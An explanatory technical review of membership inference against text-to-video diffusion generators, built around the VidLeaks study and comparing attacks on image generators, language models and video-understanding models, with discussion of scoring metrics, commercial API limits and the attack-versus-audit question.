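# Membership inference against text-to-video generators: what an outsider can learn about the training videos

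## Background: the membership question, the generators, and how attacks are scored

Membership inference is the task of deciding, from a model's behaviour, whether it was trained on a particular item. Items in the training set are members, and all others are non-members. Here the item is a video and the model is a text-to-video generator, which turns a written prompt into a short clip. The answer matters to people who make videos because developers collect training footage by the million, often from the open web and often without saying which videos they took, and some owners now dispute the practice.

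Membership inference is difficult when an outsider can only send prompts and watch the clips that come back. *VidLeaks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks under this restriction and describes itself as the first systematic study of membership inference against text-to-video generators. Most of the direct evidence on the question comes from its experiments.

### The membership game

Researchers usually state the question as a game. A referee flips a fair coin. On heads, the referee picks a random video from the training set, and on tails, a random video from outside it. The tester sees the video but not the coin, queries the target model as often as the rules allow, and then answers "member" or "non-member". Blind guessing wins half the rounds, so an attack succeeds only if it reliably wins more than half.

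The tester reduces the model's responses to a single score $s(v)$ for the video $v$ and answers "member" when the score passes a threshold. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) frames this as a hypothesis test in which the threshold sets the false-alarm rate. If 99% of non-members score below the threshold, the test wrongly flags the other 1%. This rate is guaranteed only for non-members of the same kind as those used to set the threshold.

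In the cleanest version of the game, the referee splits one pool of videos at random before training, so training is the only systematic difference between members and non-members. Someone testing a finished model cannot do this and has to find non-members elsewhere. Wang and colleagues took theirs from a separate dataset, which risks distribution shift, a systematic difference between the two groups that has nothing to do with training.

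Reza Shokri and colleagues brought membership inference to machine learning in 2017, for classifiers, the models that assign an input to a category. Early attacks relied on the fact that a classifier tends to give more confident answers, and make smaller errors, on the examples in its training set. Training corrects a model repeatedly on a finite set of examples, and some of what it learns applies only to those examples, which researchers call memorization. A tester can look for memorization in a classifier's confidence scores, but a video generator returns only a clip, so the tester has to look for it in the clip itself.

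### How a text-to-video generator learns and generates

The three generators in the VidLeaks experiments are all diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *InstructVideo*, give a compact account of the training. It runs on pairs of a video and its caption. A fixed encoder first compresses the video into a smaller array of numbers, the latent $z$, shrinking height and width by a factor of eight, so that 16 frames of 256 by 256 pixels become 16 grids of 32 by 32. The training program then picks a random step $t$ between 1 and, typically, 1,000, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape as $z$, and mixes the two:

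$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ follows a preset schedule, close to 1 at early steps and close to 0 at late ones. Where it equals 0.64, for instance, the mixture is 0.8 parts video and 0.6 parts noise. A neural network receives the mixture, the step number and the caption $c$, and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the noise that actually went in:

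$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

The program generates a clip from random noise and the user's prompt, without an input video. In each round, the network uses the prompt to predict which part of the current latent is noise, and the program removes some of that part. With the common DDIM sampling method, 20 to 50 rounds are enough. A decoder then turns the cleaned latent into frames. Different starting noise gives a different clip for the same prompt, so a tester can run one prompt five times and compare the five clips.

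The network can lower its loss by learning how videos of a certain kind look and move or by learning one particular clip, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two. With millions of clips and few repeats, learning general patterns is the only practical option for most clips, whereas training on a few clips many times favours learning them individually. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) saw this in *AnimateDiff* when they fine-tuned the motion layers of their generator on small sets of reference videos. Fifty videos were enough for the layers to learn a camera movement. With five, quality fell sharply, and they concluded that the layers were capturing texture from the reference videos instead of the shared motion. This is memorization in a very small setting, so it is weak evidence of how much a generator trained on ten million clips memorizes.

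### The three tested models

Wang and colleagues chose AnimateDiff, Mira and InstructVideo because they cover the main ways of building a text-to-video generator: adding motion to an image generator, training on video end to end, and fine-tuning a finished video generator on human preferences. Their training data are also publicly known, so a researcher can tell members from non-members. Wang and colleagues excluded three newer systems, CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo and Wan, because their training sets are proprietary or undisclosed, so nobody can check whether an attack's answers are right. VidLeaks calls these systems closed-source, a little loosely, since anyone can download their weights.

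AnimateDiff builds on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image generator whose layers process each frame as a separate picture. Guo and colleagues froze those layers and inserted a new motion module between them, a stack of attention layers that lets each frame draw on the others. They trained this module on the video dataset WebVid-10M. To keep it from learning the poorer visual quality of web video, such as blur, compression artefacts and watermarks, they first trained a small add-on, the domain adapter, to learn these flaws from single WebVid frames. They recommend removing the adapter or turning it down when generating. With the adapter at full strength, the WebVid watermark appears in the output, and it fades as they turn the adapter down.

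The watermark is a clear trace of training, but it is useless for the membership game because it points to the whole dataset rather than to any single video. AnimateDiff is also an odd target for anyone hoping to find a training video's appearance in the generated frames, because the layers that draw each frame never trained on WebVid. If the tester runs the model without the adapter, any appearance that carries over from a WebVid clip has to come through the motion module. The five-video experiment shows that such layers can hold texture, so some appearance could carry over this way, though probably not much.

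Mira comes from Tencent's ARC Lab. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Mira*, call it a "Mini-Sora", after OpenAI's generator, and intend it for clips longer than the usual two seconds. On the project page, the developers concede a significant gap to Sora in several respects, such as keeping an object's shape constant when it leaves the frame and returns. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *MiraData*, describe its architecture, a transformer that applies attention within each frame and across frames in separate steps. They trained it on their own dataset, MiraData. The "end-to-end" label is slightly inexact, because some of the within-frame layers began with weights from the image generator PixArt-alpha.

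Membership labels for Mira are less certain than they look. Ju and colleagues trained their architecture twice, once on WebVid-10M and once on MiraData, and they released MiraData in five versions, filtered more and more strictly from 788,000 clips down to 9,000. A clip drawn from the full release is certain to be a member only if the tested model trained on the full release. If the model trained on the 330,000-clip version, more than half of the clips drawn from the full release would be non-members labeled as members, and any attack would look weaker than it is.

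Yuan and colleagues made InstructVideo by fine-tuning ModelScopeT2V, a model trained on WebVid-10M, to produce clips that people like better. They picked about 20 WebVid clips for each of 45 animal species, roughly 900 in all. They added noise to a clip, had the model partly clean it up, and scored a few of the resulting frames with a separate model of human preferences. They then adjusted a small set of extra weights to raise that score. By default, this ran for 20,000 steps with eight clips at a time, or about 180 passes over each clip. So "a member of InstructVideo's training set" can mean one of the ten million clips from the original training or one of the 900 used repeatedly in fine-tuning.

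Wang and colleagues found InstructVideo the easiest of the three to attack, and they take this as a sign that preference tuning can amplify memorization. The repeated passes during tuning make this plausible, but the score being maximized rewards attractive frames, not fidelity to the original clip. Attacking ModelScopeT2V before the fine-tuning would show whether the tuning increased memorization, but VidLeaks does not include this test.

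### Where the member and non-member videos come from

WebVid began as 2.5 million video-caption pairs that Bain, Nagrani and colleagues scraped from the web for *Frozen in Time* (2021). Some captions are long and faintly poetic, while others are a short phrase followed by keywords. The later WebVid-10M has 10.7 million pairs and about 52,000 hours of video, according to the TensorFlow dataset catalogue. Willison (2022), who built a search engine for the clips, identified them as previews from the stock-footage company Shutterstock. WebVid's maintainers stopped distributing the dataset after a cease-and-desist request from Shutterstock, according to their notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *WebVid Dataset*.

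MiraData is smaller, but its clips are much longer. Ju and colleagues gathered about 173,000 clips from 156 hand-picked YouTube channels, 318,000 from the stock site Pexels, 63,000 from Videvo, 43,000 from Pixabay, and 195,000 from HD-VILA-100M, an older collection. The vision-language model GPT-4V wrote most of the caption text.

Wang and colleagues took all their non-members from Panda-70M. To build that dataset, Chen, Chao and colleagues (2024) cut 3.8 million long videos into 70.8 million short clips and used several captioning models to describe each clip.

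| Dataset | Role in VidLeaks | Clips | Average length | Average caption | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVid-10M | members for AnimateDiff and InstructVideo | 10.7 million | 18 s | 12 words | 360p |
| MiraData | members for Mira | 788,000 | 72 s | 318 words | 720p |
| Panda-70M | non-members for all three | 70.8 million | 8.5 s | 13 words | 720p |

Someone could sort many of these videos correctly without using a generator, because WebVid clips are low-resolution and carry a prominent watermark, while Panda-70M clips are sharper and have no watermark.

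Panda-70M and MiraData may also overlap, because all of Panda-70M's long videos and about a quarter of MiraData come from HD-VILA-100M. VidLeaks describes Panda-70M as disjoint from every training source. For Mira, that could be true of the clip files but not of the footage. The overlap is probably small, since even if each of MiraData's 195,000 HD-VILA clips came from a different long video, they would account for about 5% of the 3.8 million behind Panda-70M. But clips wrongly labelled as non-members would make an attack on Mira look worse than it is, and even a few can matter because of how attacks are scored, as explained below.

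### Keyframes and CLIP similarity

Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so most analysis uses a few representative frames, called keyframes. Methods for choosing them vary. Chen and colleagues take one frame per second, while Wang and colleagues use the standard frame-selection tools of FFmpeg, a free video-processing program.

To compare a keyframe with a generated frame, VidLeaks uses CLIP, a model that learned from millions of image-text pairs to place matching images and texts close together in one space of vectors. Each frame becomes a vector, and the CLIP similarity of two frames is the cosine of the angle between their vectors $a$ and $b$:

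$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. CLIP vectors have hundreds of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

CLIP similarity reflects what a picture is about more than how its pixels are arranged. For this reason, Ju and colleagues use it as a semantic measure and use another model, DINO, for structure. Two unrelated shots of a surfer at sunset will therefore score high against each other. This complicates membership inference, because a competent generator, given a good description of a video it never trained on, will still produce frames with a high CLIP similarity to that video. The tester has to look for similarity beyond what the description alone would produce.

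Score differences between methods can be small. Guo and colleagues compared the smoothness of three animation methods using human rankings and a CLIP measure. The average ranks, where higher is better, ranged from 1.56 to 2.83, and the CLIP scores ranged from 96.57 to 98.00.

### Scoring an attack

At a given threshold, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the attack's accuracy on members and on non-members, $(\text{TPR} + 1 - \text{FPR})/2$, so having more of one group in the test set does not inflate it.

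AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Random guessing gives 50%. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold goes from strict to lenient. TPR at 1% FPR is the height of that curve where the threshold wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members, which is the share of members the attack correctly identifies at that threshold. Random guessing gives 1%.

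A small invented example shows how AUC and TPR can diverge. Attacks A and B each score the same ten videos, five members and five non-members. To keep the arithmetic simple, both attacks produce the same ten scores and differ only in which video gets which score.

| Score | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | member | member |
| 0.89 | non-member | member |
| 0.86 | member | member |
| 0.85 | member | member |
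| 0.83 | member | non-member |
| 0.80 | non-member | non-member |
| 0.79 | member | non-member |
| 0.76 | non-member | non-member |
| 0.72 | non-member | non-member |
| 0.70 | non-member | member |

Five members and five non-members make 25 pairs. In attack A, the top member outscores all five non-members, the next three members outscore four each, and the last outscores three. The member therefore outscores the non-member in 5 + 12 + 3 = 20 of the 25 pairs, an AUC of 80%. In attack B, four members outscore all five non-members and the fifth outscores none, which also gives 20 of 25 pairs and an AUC of 80%.

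Now suppose the tester will tolerate no false accusations. With five non-members, the FPR can only change in steps of 20 percentage points, so zero is the only strict setting available. Attack A must set its threshold above 0.89, the highest non-member score, and catches one member in five, a TPR of 20%. Attack B can set its threshold just above 0.83 and catches four in five, a TPR of 80%, even though the two attacks have the same AUC. A single high-scoring non-member causes attack A's low TPR but has little effect on its AUC, which averages over every threshold, including those too lenient to justify accusing a company.

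Nicholas Carlini and colleagues pressed this point in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021). They noted that many earlier papers reported results equivalent to false positive rates (FPRs) between 3% and 40%, which they considered too high to mean much in practice. One standard attack, which thresholds the model's loss, caught 0% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, worse than guessing. They asked researchers to plot the full curve on a logarithmic scale and to report the true positive rate at a fixed low FPR such as 0.1% or 0.001%. The field has largely accepted this argument. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) reports a growing consensus that average accuracy is not a meaningful measure of these attacks, and *LeakBoost* (2026) reports AUC only in a supplement.

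Wang and colleagues say they emphasize TPR at 1% FPR, but the figures in their abstract are AUCs, and a high AUC can accompany a low TPR at that threshold. On AnimateDiff, a tester with no labelled videos gets their headline AUC of 82.92% but a TPR of 12.60%. On Mira, even a classifier trained on labelled videos has an AUC of 87.45% and a TPR of 12.00%, so it misses 88 of every 100 members. The two measures can also rank models differently. With the same kind of classifier, AUC is higher on InstructVideo than on AnimateDiff (98.04% against 93.46%), but TPR at 1% FPR is lower (45.00% against 49.58%).

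These TPR figures are also less precise than their two decimals suggest. For the classifier tests, Wang and colleagues collected about 500 members and 500 non-members per model and kept a fifth for testing, roughly 100 of each. At 1% FPR the threshold therefore depends on the one or two highest-scoring non-members, so a couple of mislabelled Panda-70M clips could move the Mira result. One false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true false alarm rate anywhere from a few hundredths of a percent to about 5%. The tests without labelled videos use all 500 non-members and are somewhat more reliable. None of the VidLeaks test sets is big enough for the 0.1% rate that Carlini and colleagues suggest, since a single false alarm at that rate requires a thousand non-members.

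## Who the outsider is and what the model lets them see

In the VidLeaks experiments, Wang and colleagues let every tester send prompts and watch clips, but hide the model's parameters, architecture and training data. The testers differ in how many labelled videos they already hold. Papers tend to describe this prior knowledge and the tester's access to the model together as the "threat model", but they are separate. With the same access to AnimateDiff, a tester who can train on labelled videos gets an AUC about ten points higher than one who has none.

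### Three levels of access

A tester with white-box access has the model's weights and runs the generator on their own computer, with only the list of training videos hidden from them. They can compress the target video into its latent, mix in noise at any step and attach any caption. They can then read the network's prediction, the loss, the internal activations and the gradients, which show how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly.

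This level of access is more common than the secrecy around commercial generators suggests. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that at least one model with downloadable weights placed in the top three of a November 2026 ranking by human raters who did not know which model had made each clip. The three generators in VidLeaks are also open, so Wang and colleagues could have measured the loss on every target video, but they worked from prompts alone to imitate someone using a closed service.

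A grey-box tester cannot see the weights but can query the noise predictor directly, while a black-box tester gets only the finished product.

| Access | What the tester sends | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | any video, caption and step, on their own hardware | predicted noise, loss, gradients, activations, weights |
| Grey-box | a noised latent, a step number and a caption | the predicted noise |
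| Black-box | a prompt, and sometimes an image | a finished clip |

A tester probably loses little by having grey-box rather than white-box access. For classifiers, earlier theory suggests that a single number computed from the model's output is enough to judge membership, at least in the limit, and that seeing the internals adds nothing. If something similar holds for generators, a tester who can read the predicted noise already has most of what the weights would reveal about membership, because the loss can be computed directly from the prediction.

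Moving to black-box access removes much more information, because the tester can only send the model a description of the target video, not the video itself. The wording of that description, the random starting noise and 20 to 50 rounds of denoising can all obscure any trace of training in the generated clip.

### What a noise predictor gives away

Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, work out how much a grey-box tester can learn. They begin with an ideal network, one with the lowest possible loss on a finite training set. Given a noisy input, this network outputs an average of the training examples, with more weight on those closer to the input. When the noise is small, nearly all the weight falls on the nearest example. If the candidate is itself a training example, the network reconstructs it almost exactly. Otherwise it reconstructs something close to a nearby training example instead.

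Do and Alabi illustrate a complication with a training set of just two numbers, −1 and 1. Suppose the candidate is 0. Both examples are equally close, so they share the weight, and their average is exactly 0. The network appears to reconstruct perfectly a number it never trained on, and earlier attacks, which check only how close the reconstruction lands, would call it a member. DIME therefore also measures how widely the contributing examples are spread. If $Y$ is a training example drawn with the network's weights and $x$ is the candidate, the quantity of interest is (leaving out a scale factor that is close to 1 when the noise is small)

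$$M = \lVert \mathbb{E}[Y] - x \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(Y)$$

The first term is the error of the average, which they call bias, and the second is the spread, which they call crowding. For the candidate 0, the bias is 0 and the crowding is 1, so $M$ is 1. For the candidate 0.5, nearly all the weight falls on 1, so the bias is 0.25 and the crowding is about 0. For the candidate 1, a true member, both are about 0.

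A tester can estimate both the bias and the crowding from queries. They send the candidate, slightly scaled down but with no noise added, together with a step number, and then send copies with small random changes. An ideal network predicts almost no noise for a training example, so the size of the predicted noise estimates the bias. The difference between the predictions for the original and the altered copies estimates the crowding. This takes at least two queries.

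On a generator trained on 25,000 small images, 31 queries identified 50.77% of members at a 1% false positive rate, against 16.95% for the best earlier method. On a much larger generator of 256 by 256 images, DIME identified 15.27%, only a little above the 12.60% that VidLeaks reports on AnimateDiff from prompts alone. The models and data differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a tester with so much less access should do far worse, and the small gap is a reason to suspect that distribution shift contributes to the VidLeaks figure.

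DIME's results also depend on labelled examples. Do and Alabi choose the step, the size of the random changes and the balance between the two terms by maximizing AUC on labelled members and non-members. A grey-box tester without labels would have to guess these settings and would presumably do worse. Do and Alabi ran every test on an image generator on their own hardware, without text prompts. They believe the method can extend to text-conditioned models but concede that the theory does not carry over directly. A tester of a text-to-video generator would also need a caption and the encoder that produces the latent.

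They nevertheless present it as an attack on deployed systems, such as "a hosted diffusion-model API" that accepts a noised input and a step number, but name no service that works this way.

### What commercial video services expose

Google offers its Veo 3.1 generator to developers through the Gemini API, an interface for sending requests from a program. According to Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*, the caller supplies a prompt and optional images, and can set the clip's shape, resolution and length and whether people may appear. The Veo 3 models also accept a seed, a number meant to fix the random part of generation, though Google warns that the same seed does not guarantee the same clip.

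Runway, a video-generation company, has a similar interface. As of January 2026, Runway's *API Reference* listed an input image as required for the Gen-4 Turbo model and text as optional, so nobody could have run a text-only test on that model. Cloudflare, which offers Runway's newer Gen-4.5 through its own platform, lists the prompt as required and the image as optional.

| | Veo 3.1 | Gen-4 Turbo | Gen-4.5 |
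|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt limit | 1,024 tokens | 1,000 characters | 1,000 characters |
| Input image | optional: first frame, last frame or up to three references | required: first frame | optional |
| Length | 4, 6 or 8 s | 2 to 10 s | 2 to 10 s |
| Seed | accepted, repeat not guaranteed | accepted, gives "similar results" | accepted, for "reproducible results" |
| Guidance strength, denoising rounds | no control | no control | no control |
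| Noised input, step number | no control | no control | no control |
| Output | finished clip with sound | finished clip | link to finished clip |

None of these services accepts a noised input or returns a noise prediction, so DIME cannot run against them through the documented interface. Runway's video-to-video service comes closest, since it accepts any uploaded video along with a prompt, but it returns an edited clip, and the caller cannot choose the noise or see the prediction. Grey-box access to commercial video generators would therefore need the developer's cooperation. Providing it would not burden the developer much, since a test can take as few as two passes through the network and the weights never leave the developer's servers. An auditor would still need some assurance that the queries are run on the same model the public uses.

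Even black-box access is narrower in practice than in VidLeaks. Google runs generated videos through safety filters and memorization checks before the caller receives them. The memorization checks are meant to block clips that closely copy training videos, which would be a tester's best evidence. A block would itself be a clue if the caller could tell it from an ordinary failure. Google can also rewrite the prompt before generation unless the caller disables this, as described in Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter*.

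The limits on prompt and video length matter too. MiraData's captions average 318 words, roughly 1,900 characters, so a typical one would not fit in a Runway prompt. The dataset's videos average 72 seconds, and even Google's newer Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash generates at most 15 seconds, according to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026).

A tester also has to know which model generated a clip. In January 2026, the only models on Runway's text-to-video service were Google's, so a creator who used it to test Runway's own models would have been testing Veo. Versions also change quickly enough that a copyright dispute can easily outlast one. Mediasat reports that Omni 1.2 arrived on 5 November 2026, a little over two months after Omni 1.1. Google deletes generated clips from its servers after two days, so a tester who wants evidence has to save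 them.

Wang and colleagues ran their models themselves, so they controlled settings that commercial services hide, including guidance strength (how strongly the prompt steers generation) and the number of denoising rounds. They also tried randomizing these two settings as a defence. For a tester with no labelled videos, the AUC on AnimateDiff stayed between 82.5% and 84%, and they concluded that such light changes do not meaningfully suppress the signal. But at the strict threshold, the share of members this tester caught fell from 12.60% to 9.80% with random guidance and to 8.40% with a random number of rounds. For a tester with labelled videos, the share rose under both changes, so some of the movement is probably chance.

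### Starting from a frame of the target video

If a model accepts image input, a tester can upload the target video's opening frame, let the model continue from there, and compare the result with the real video. Suppose the video opens on an empty street and a red bus pulls in from the left after three seconds. If the prompt does not mention the bus, a generated red bus that pulls in from the left at about the same time would be strong evidence that the model was trained on the video. Veo also lets the tester fix the last frame, so the model generates only the middle, but this makes it easier for a model that was not trained on the video to guess right.

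The uploaded frame, however, makes the simplest measurement unreliable, because it will make generated frames resemble the target whether or not the target was a training video. A useful score would have to exclude whatever the opening frame already shows and measure only later events. It would also need a baseline, such as how well the same model continues videos that it certainly never trained on. Wang and colleagues sent only text, so their results don't show how much an image would help. Some owners will also not want to upload a frame, because doing so gives the developer part of the disputed footage.

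### Who asks, and what a mistake costs

For a rights holder, such as a filmmaker or a stock-footage company, a false positive means accusing a developer who never used the footage, perhaps in court. Large libraries will produce false positives even at a strict threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, a company that tests 10,000 clips the developer never used should expect about 100 flags. A false negative leads the owner to drop a valid claim. At the same threshold, the text-only attack on AnimateDiff misses most training clips, so it is more likely to miss a clip that was used than to flag one that wasn't.

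Some owners don't need the test. Wang and colleagues report that a video dataset for the Open-Sora project disappeared from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, after the stock site Pexels filed a takedown request. Pexels could look through the dataset because it was public. Membership inference is meant for cases where outsiders can't do this, such as the dispute over OpenAI's Sora, which Wang and colleagues also describe. In 2024 YouTube's chief executive said that training Sora on YouTube videos would "clearly violate" the platform's terms, and OpenAI's technology chief declined to confirm whether the company had done so.

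A person who appears in a video usually has one clip to test and no legal department. A false positive causes them some worry and an unnecessary deletion request, but a false negative can be worse. This is particularly true in a case that Do and Alabi raise, where someone asks a company to delete their data and then tests whether the model still reflects it. A wrong "non-member" result would lead them to believe that the footage no longer influences the model. Some people cannot run the test properly. Google restricts Veo 3.1 to an adults-only setting in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa, so someone there who was filmed as a child cannot generate a clip that resembles the original.

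Competitors have less at stake in any single answer, because a wrong one leads to an ordinary business loss. A company that wants to know what its rival trained on can test a few thousand clips from one stock library and see whether the share flagged as training data is well above the false positive rate. Random errors matter less in such a count, but the result would still mislead if the library differed systematically from the non-member clips used to set the threshold. A false positive might lead the company to license footage that gave its rival no advantage, and a false negative might lead it to overlook a source worth buying.

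A regulator's mistakes mainly affect others. A false positive could lead to an investigation or fine for an innocent company, and a false negative could officially clear a guilty one, making later complaints harder to pursue. But a regulator with the power to demand training records does not have to base a case on a score. It can use the test to decide which companies to ask, and for that purpose it can tolerate far more false positives than a rights holder who is about to sue. It could also ask for the grey-box access that commercial services do not offer.

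### Attack or audit

Whether to call a membership test an attack or an audit depends on who is entitled to the answer, since the queries and the score are the same whoever runs it. Suppose a hospital trains a generator on videos of its patients. An outsider who shows that someone's video was in the training set learns that the person was a patient there, and Do and Alabi count that disclosure as a harm in itself. Even a false positive could hurt the person in the video, because others may believe it. The same test is an audit if the patient runs it on their own video.

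The ambiguity extends to publishing the method, because a creator and a snoop can both download the attack code. Wang and colleagues say they deliberately avoided releasing "turnkey attack tools", but they also published their code, with instructions for reproducing the main results.

Defences create a similar conflict, because whatever hides members from attackers also hides them from auditors. Do and Alabi tested this with differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can influence the model. Ignoring a negligible term, the share of members an attack catches can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false positive rate, where $\varepsilon$ is the privacy parameter. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and a 1% false positive rate, no attack can catch more than about 2.7% of members. They trained a generator on 1,000 photographs of faces, and DIME caught 22.4% of them at that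 false positive rate. After private training on the same photographs, it caught at most 1.2%, and its AUC fell from 86.9% to about 52%. An auditor would have found almost no sign that the developer had used the photographs.

Wang and colleagues consider this kind of training too expensive for large generators. For now, an auditor of a commercial service is more likely to encounter an output filter like Google's memorization check, which can withhold the clips that give the strongest evidence of membership and requires no change to the training.

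## Why video differs from images and text as a target

How much a black-box tester can learn depends largely on whether the model accepts the disputed item as input. A tester can give a language model the disputed article word by word, and can show some models the disputed video and ask what happens in it. A text-to-video generator accepts only a text description, and the clip it returns can differ from the disputed video in almost every pixel even if that video was in the training set.

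### Text: checking one word at a time

A language model writes by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. At each position it computes a probability for every possible token. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens that occur in the training texts, so a tester who can read the probabilities can measure how well the model predicts a given text. The usual summary is perplexity, where $p_i$ is the probability of the text's $i$-th token and $n$ is the number of tokens:

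$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

Low perplexity suggests that a text was in the training set, but many commercial interfaces return only the generated text, without the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. Researchers call this the label-only setting, and it is the closest text equivalent of a video service that returns only clips.

*Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) first shows that an existing label-only attack fails. The tester gives the model the opening of a text and has it write the rest, then repeats this with slightly altered openings. The alterations swap 15% of the words with their neighbours, replace 15% of them, or translate the opening into another language and back. If the text was in the training data, the continuations should stay close to the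 original despite the changes. On Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, the attack did no better than guessing. He, Li and colleagues attribute this to such models seeing each text only once or a few times in training, which leaves a trace too faint for such coarse changes to reveal.

Their own attack, PETAL, estimates the missing probabilities. The tester first runs a different, open model on some text and records the token it generates at each position and the probability it assigns to the real token. They measure how close in meaning the two tokens are and fit a straight line that converts closeness into probability. Then they feed the disputed text to the target model one prefix at a time and compare each token it generates with the real next token. They use the line to estimate the real token's probability at each position, and calculate a perplexity from those estimates.

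Suppose the line converts a closeness of 1 into a probability of 0.65 and a closeness of 0.5 into 0.35. If the target model gets two tokens of a three-token text exactly right and one half right, the estimated perplexity is 1.89. If it gets one exactly right and two half right, the estimated perplexity is 2.32. The first text looks more like a member because its perplexity is lower.

He and colleagues compared the attacks on WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia texts:

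| Attack | What the tester sees | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | token probabilities | 64% | 6.2% |
| Min-K%, which uses only the least likely tokens | token probabilities | 66% | 8.8% |
| Altered openings, best of three versions | text only | 51% | 1.0% |
| PETAL | text only | 64% | 4.9% |

These attacks work almost as well when the probabilities are hidden, but none of them is strong. PETAL misses 95 of every 100 members at the strict threshold. Other researchers have objected that the members and non-members in such benchmarks come from different periods, so some of PETAL's AUC may come from detecting a text's age rather than its use in training.

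PETAL works as well as it does because a 200-token text provides 200 separate measurements. If the model predicts a token wrongly, the tester supplies the correct one and continues, so an early mistake doesn't spoil the later measurements. With a text-to-video generator, the tester can't correct the clip once it drifts away from the target video.

### Models that watch a video and answer in text

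The closest equivalent for video is a video-understanding model, which takes a video and a question and answers in text. The tester can submit the target video itself, and two recent attacks depend on this.

Yu and Wang (2025), in *Vid-SME*, give the model the same video twice, once with its frames in order and once reversed. They measure the model's uncertainty by its entropy, which is low when one token gets most of the probability and high when the probability is spread across many. They expect the model to be unusually confident about a training video with its frames in order, and to lose more confidence when the frames are reversed than it would for a video it wasn't trained on.

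When a model chooses between two tokens, its probabilities for a member video might be 0.9 and 0.1 in the natural order and 0.5 each in reverse. The Shannon entropy is then 0.325 in the natural order and 0.693 in reverse, a difference of −0.368. For a non-member, the probabilities might be 0.7 and 0.3 in the natural order and 0.5 each in reverse, which gives entropies of 0.611 and 0.693 and a difference of −0.082. The attack computes this difference at every position that holds part of the video, averages the lowest few, and labels the video a member if the average is low enough.

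Yu and Wang use a more flexible measure, Sharma–Mittal entropy, which has two adjustable settings, $q$ and $r$. To compute it, they raise each token's probability to the power $q$ and add up the results. With $P$ for that sum, the entropy is

$$S = \frac{P^{(1-r)/(1-q)} - 1}{1-r}$$

As $q$ and $r$ both approach 1, this becomes the Shannon entropy. The attack sets $q$ between 1 and 2 according to how much movement a video contains, and $r$ between 1 and 1.1 according to how much its brightness varies, because both affect the model's confidence whether or not it trained on the video. On an open model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B, Yu and Wang report an AUC 28.3% higher than earlier attacks and a true positive rate at 5% FPR 293% higher. Random guessing would identify 5% of members at that FPR, so if an earlier attack did no better than guessing, a 293% improvement would bring the rate to only about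 20%.

Vid-SME is a grey-box attack because it needs the raw scores behind the model's token probabilities. It compares a video with the same video in reverse, using the same frames and question, so much of the effect of the video's content cancels out. A tester of a text-to-video generator could imitate this only after generation, by checking whether the generated clip resembles the target more closely when both play forwards than when one plays backwards. A generator that had never trained on the target would probably pass that check too, because it would also tend to show people walking forwards and water falling downwards.

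Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models*, need only the text that the model returns. They ask the model to describe the video at a low temperature and again at a high one, where temperature controls how random its word choice is, and measure how close each description is to a reference text for the video. If the model has learned one particular description, the low-temperature answer should stay near it and the high-temperature answer should differ more, so a large gap suggests that the video was in the training data. They then train simple classifiers on these measurements together with the video's length and amount of movement.

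The attack has a reported AUC of 68% and accuracy of 63% against LLaVA-Video-7B. Members came from the model's published tuning data and non-members from another dataset. The two groups were matched by length but not by movement. Because the classifier uses the amount of movement in each video, part of the score could come from a difference between the datasets. The tester also needs a reference text, labelled videos to train on and a service that lets users set the temperature. The finished output alone gives a modest signal, even when the tester can submit the exact video.

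### Images: describing the item and comparing the results

Testing an image generator that takes only text is much like testing a video generator. The tester has to describe the disputed image, generate new images from the description and look for a suspicious resemblance.

Pang and Wang, in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models*, test whether an image was in the training data by sending its caption to the generator several times. If the image has no caption, a captioning model writes one. An image-recognition model turns the original and each generated image into vectors, and the tester averages the cosine similarities between the original's vector and the others. To learn which similarities indicate membership, the tester fine-tunes a separate generator, called a shadow model, on their own images and trains a classifier on the resulting similarities.

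Pang and Wang tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 after fine-tuning it on 100 captioned photographs of faces. The AUC was 93–94%, and the attack identified 53–60% of members at 1% FPR. To get these results, the tester needed neither the original captions nor any of the target's training images, but did need a captioning model tuned to imitate the style of the training captions. Without this tuning, the AUC fell to about 60%.

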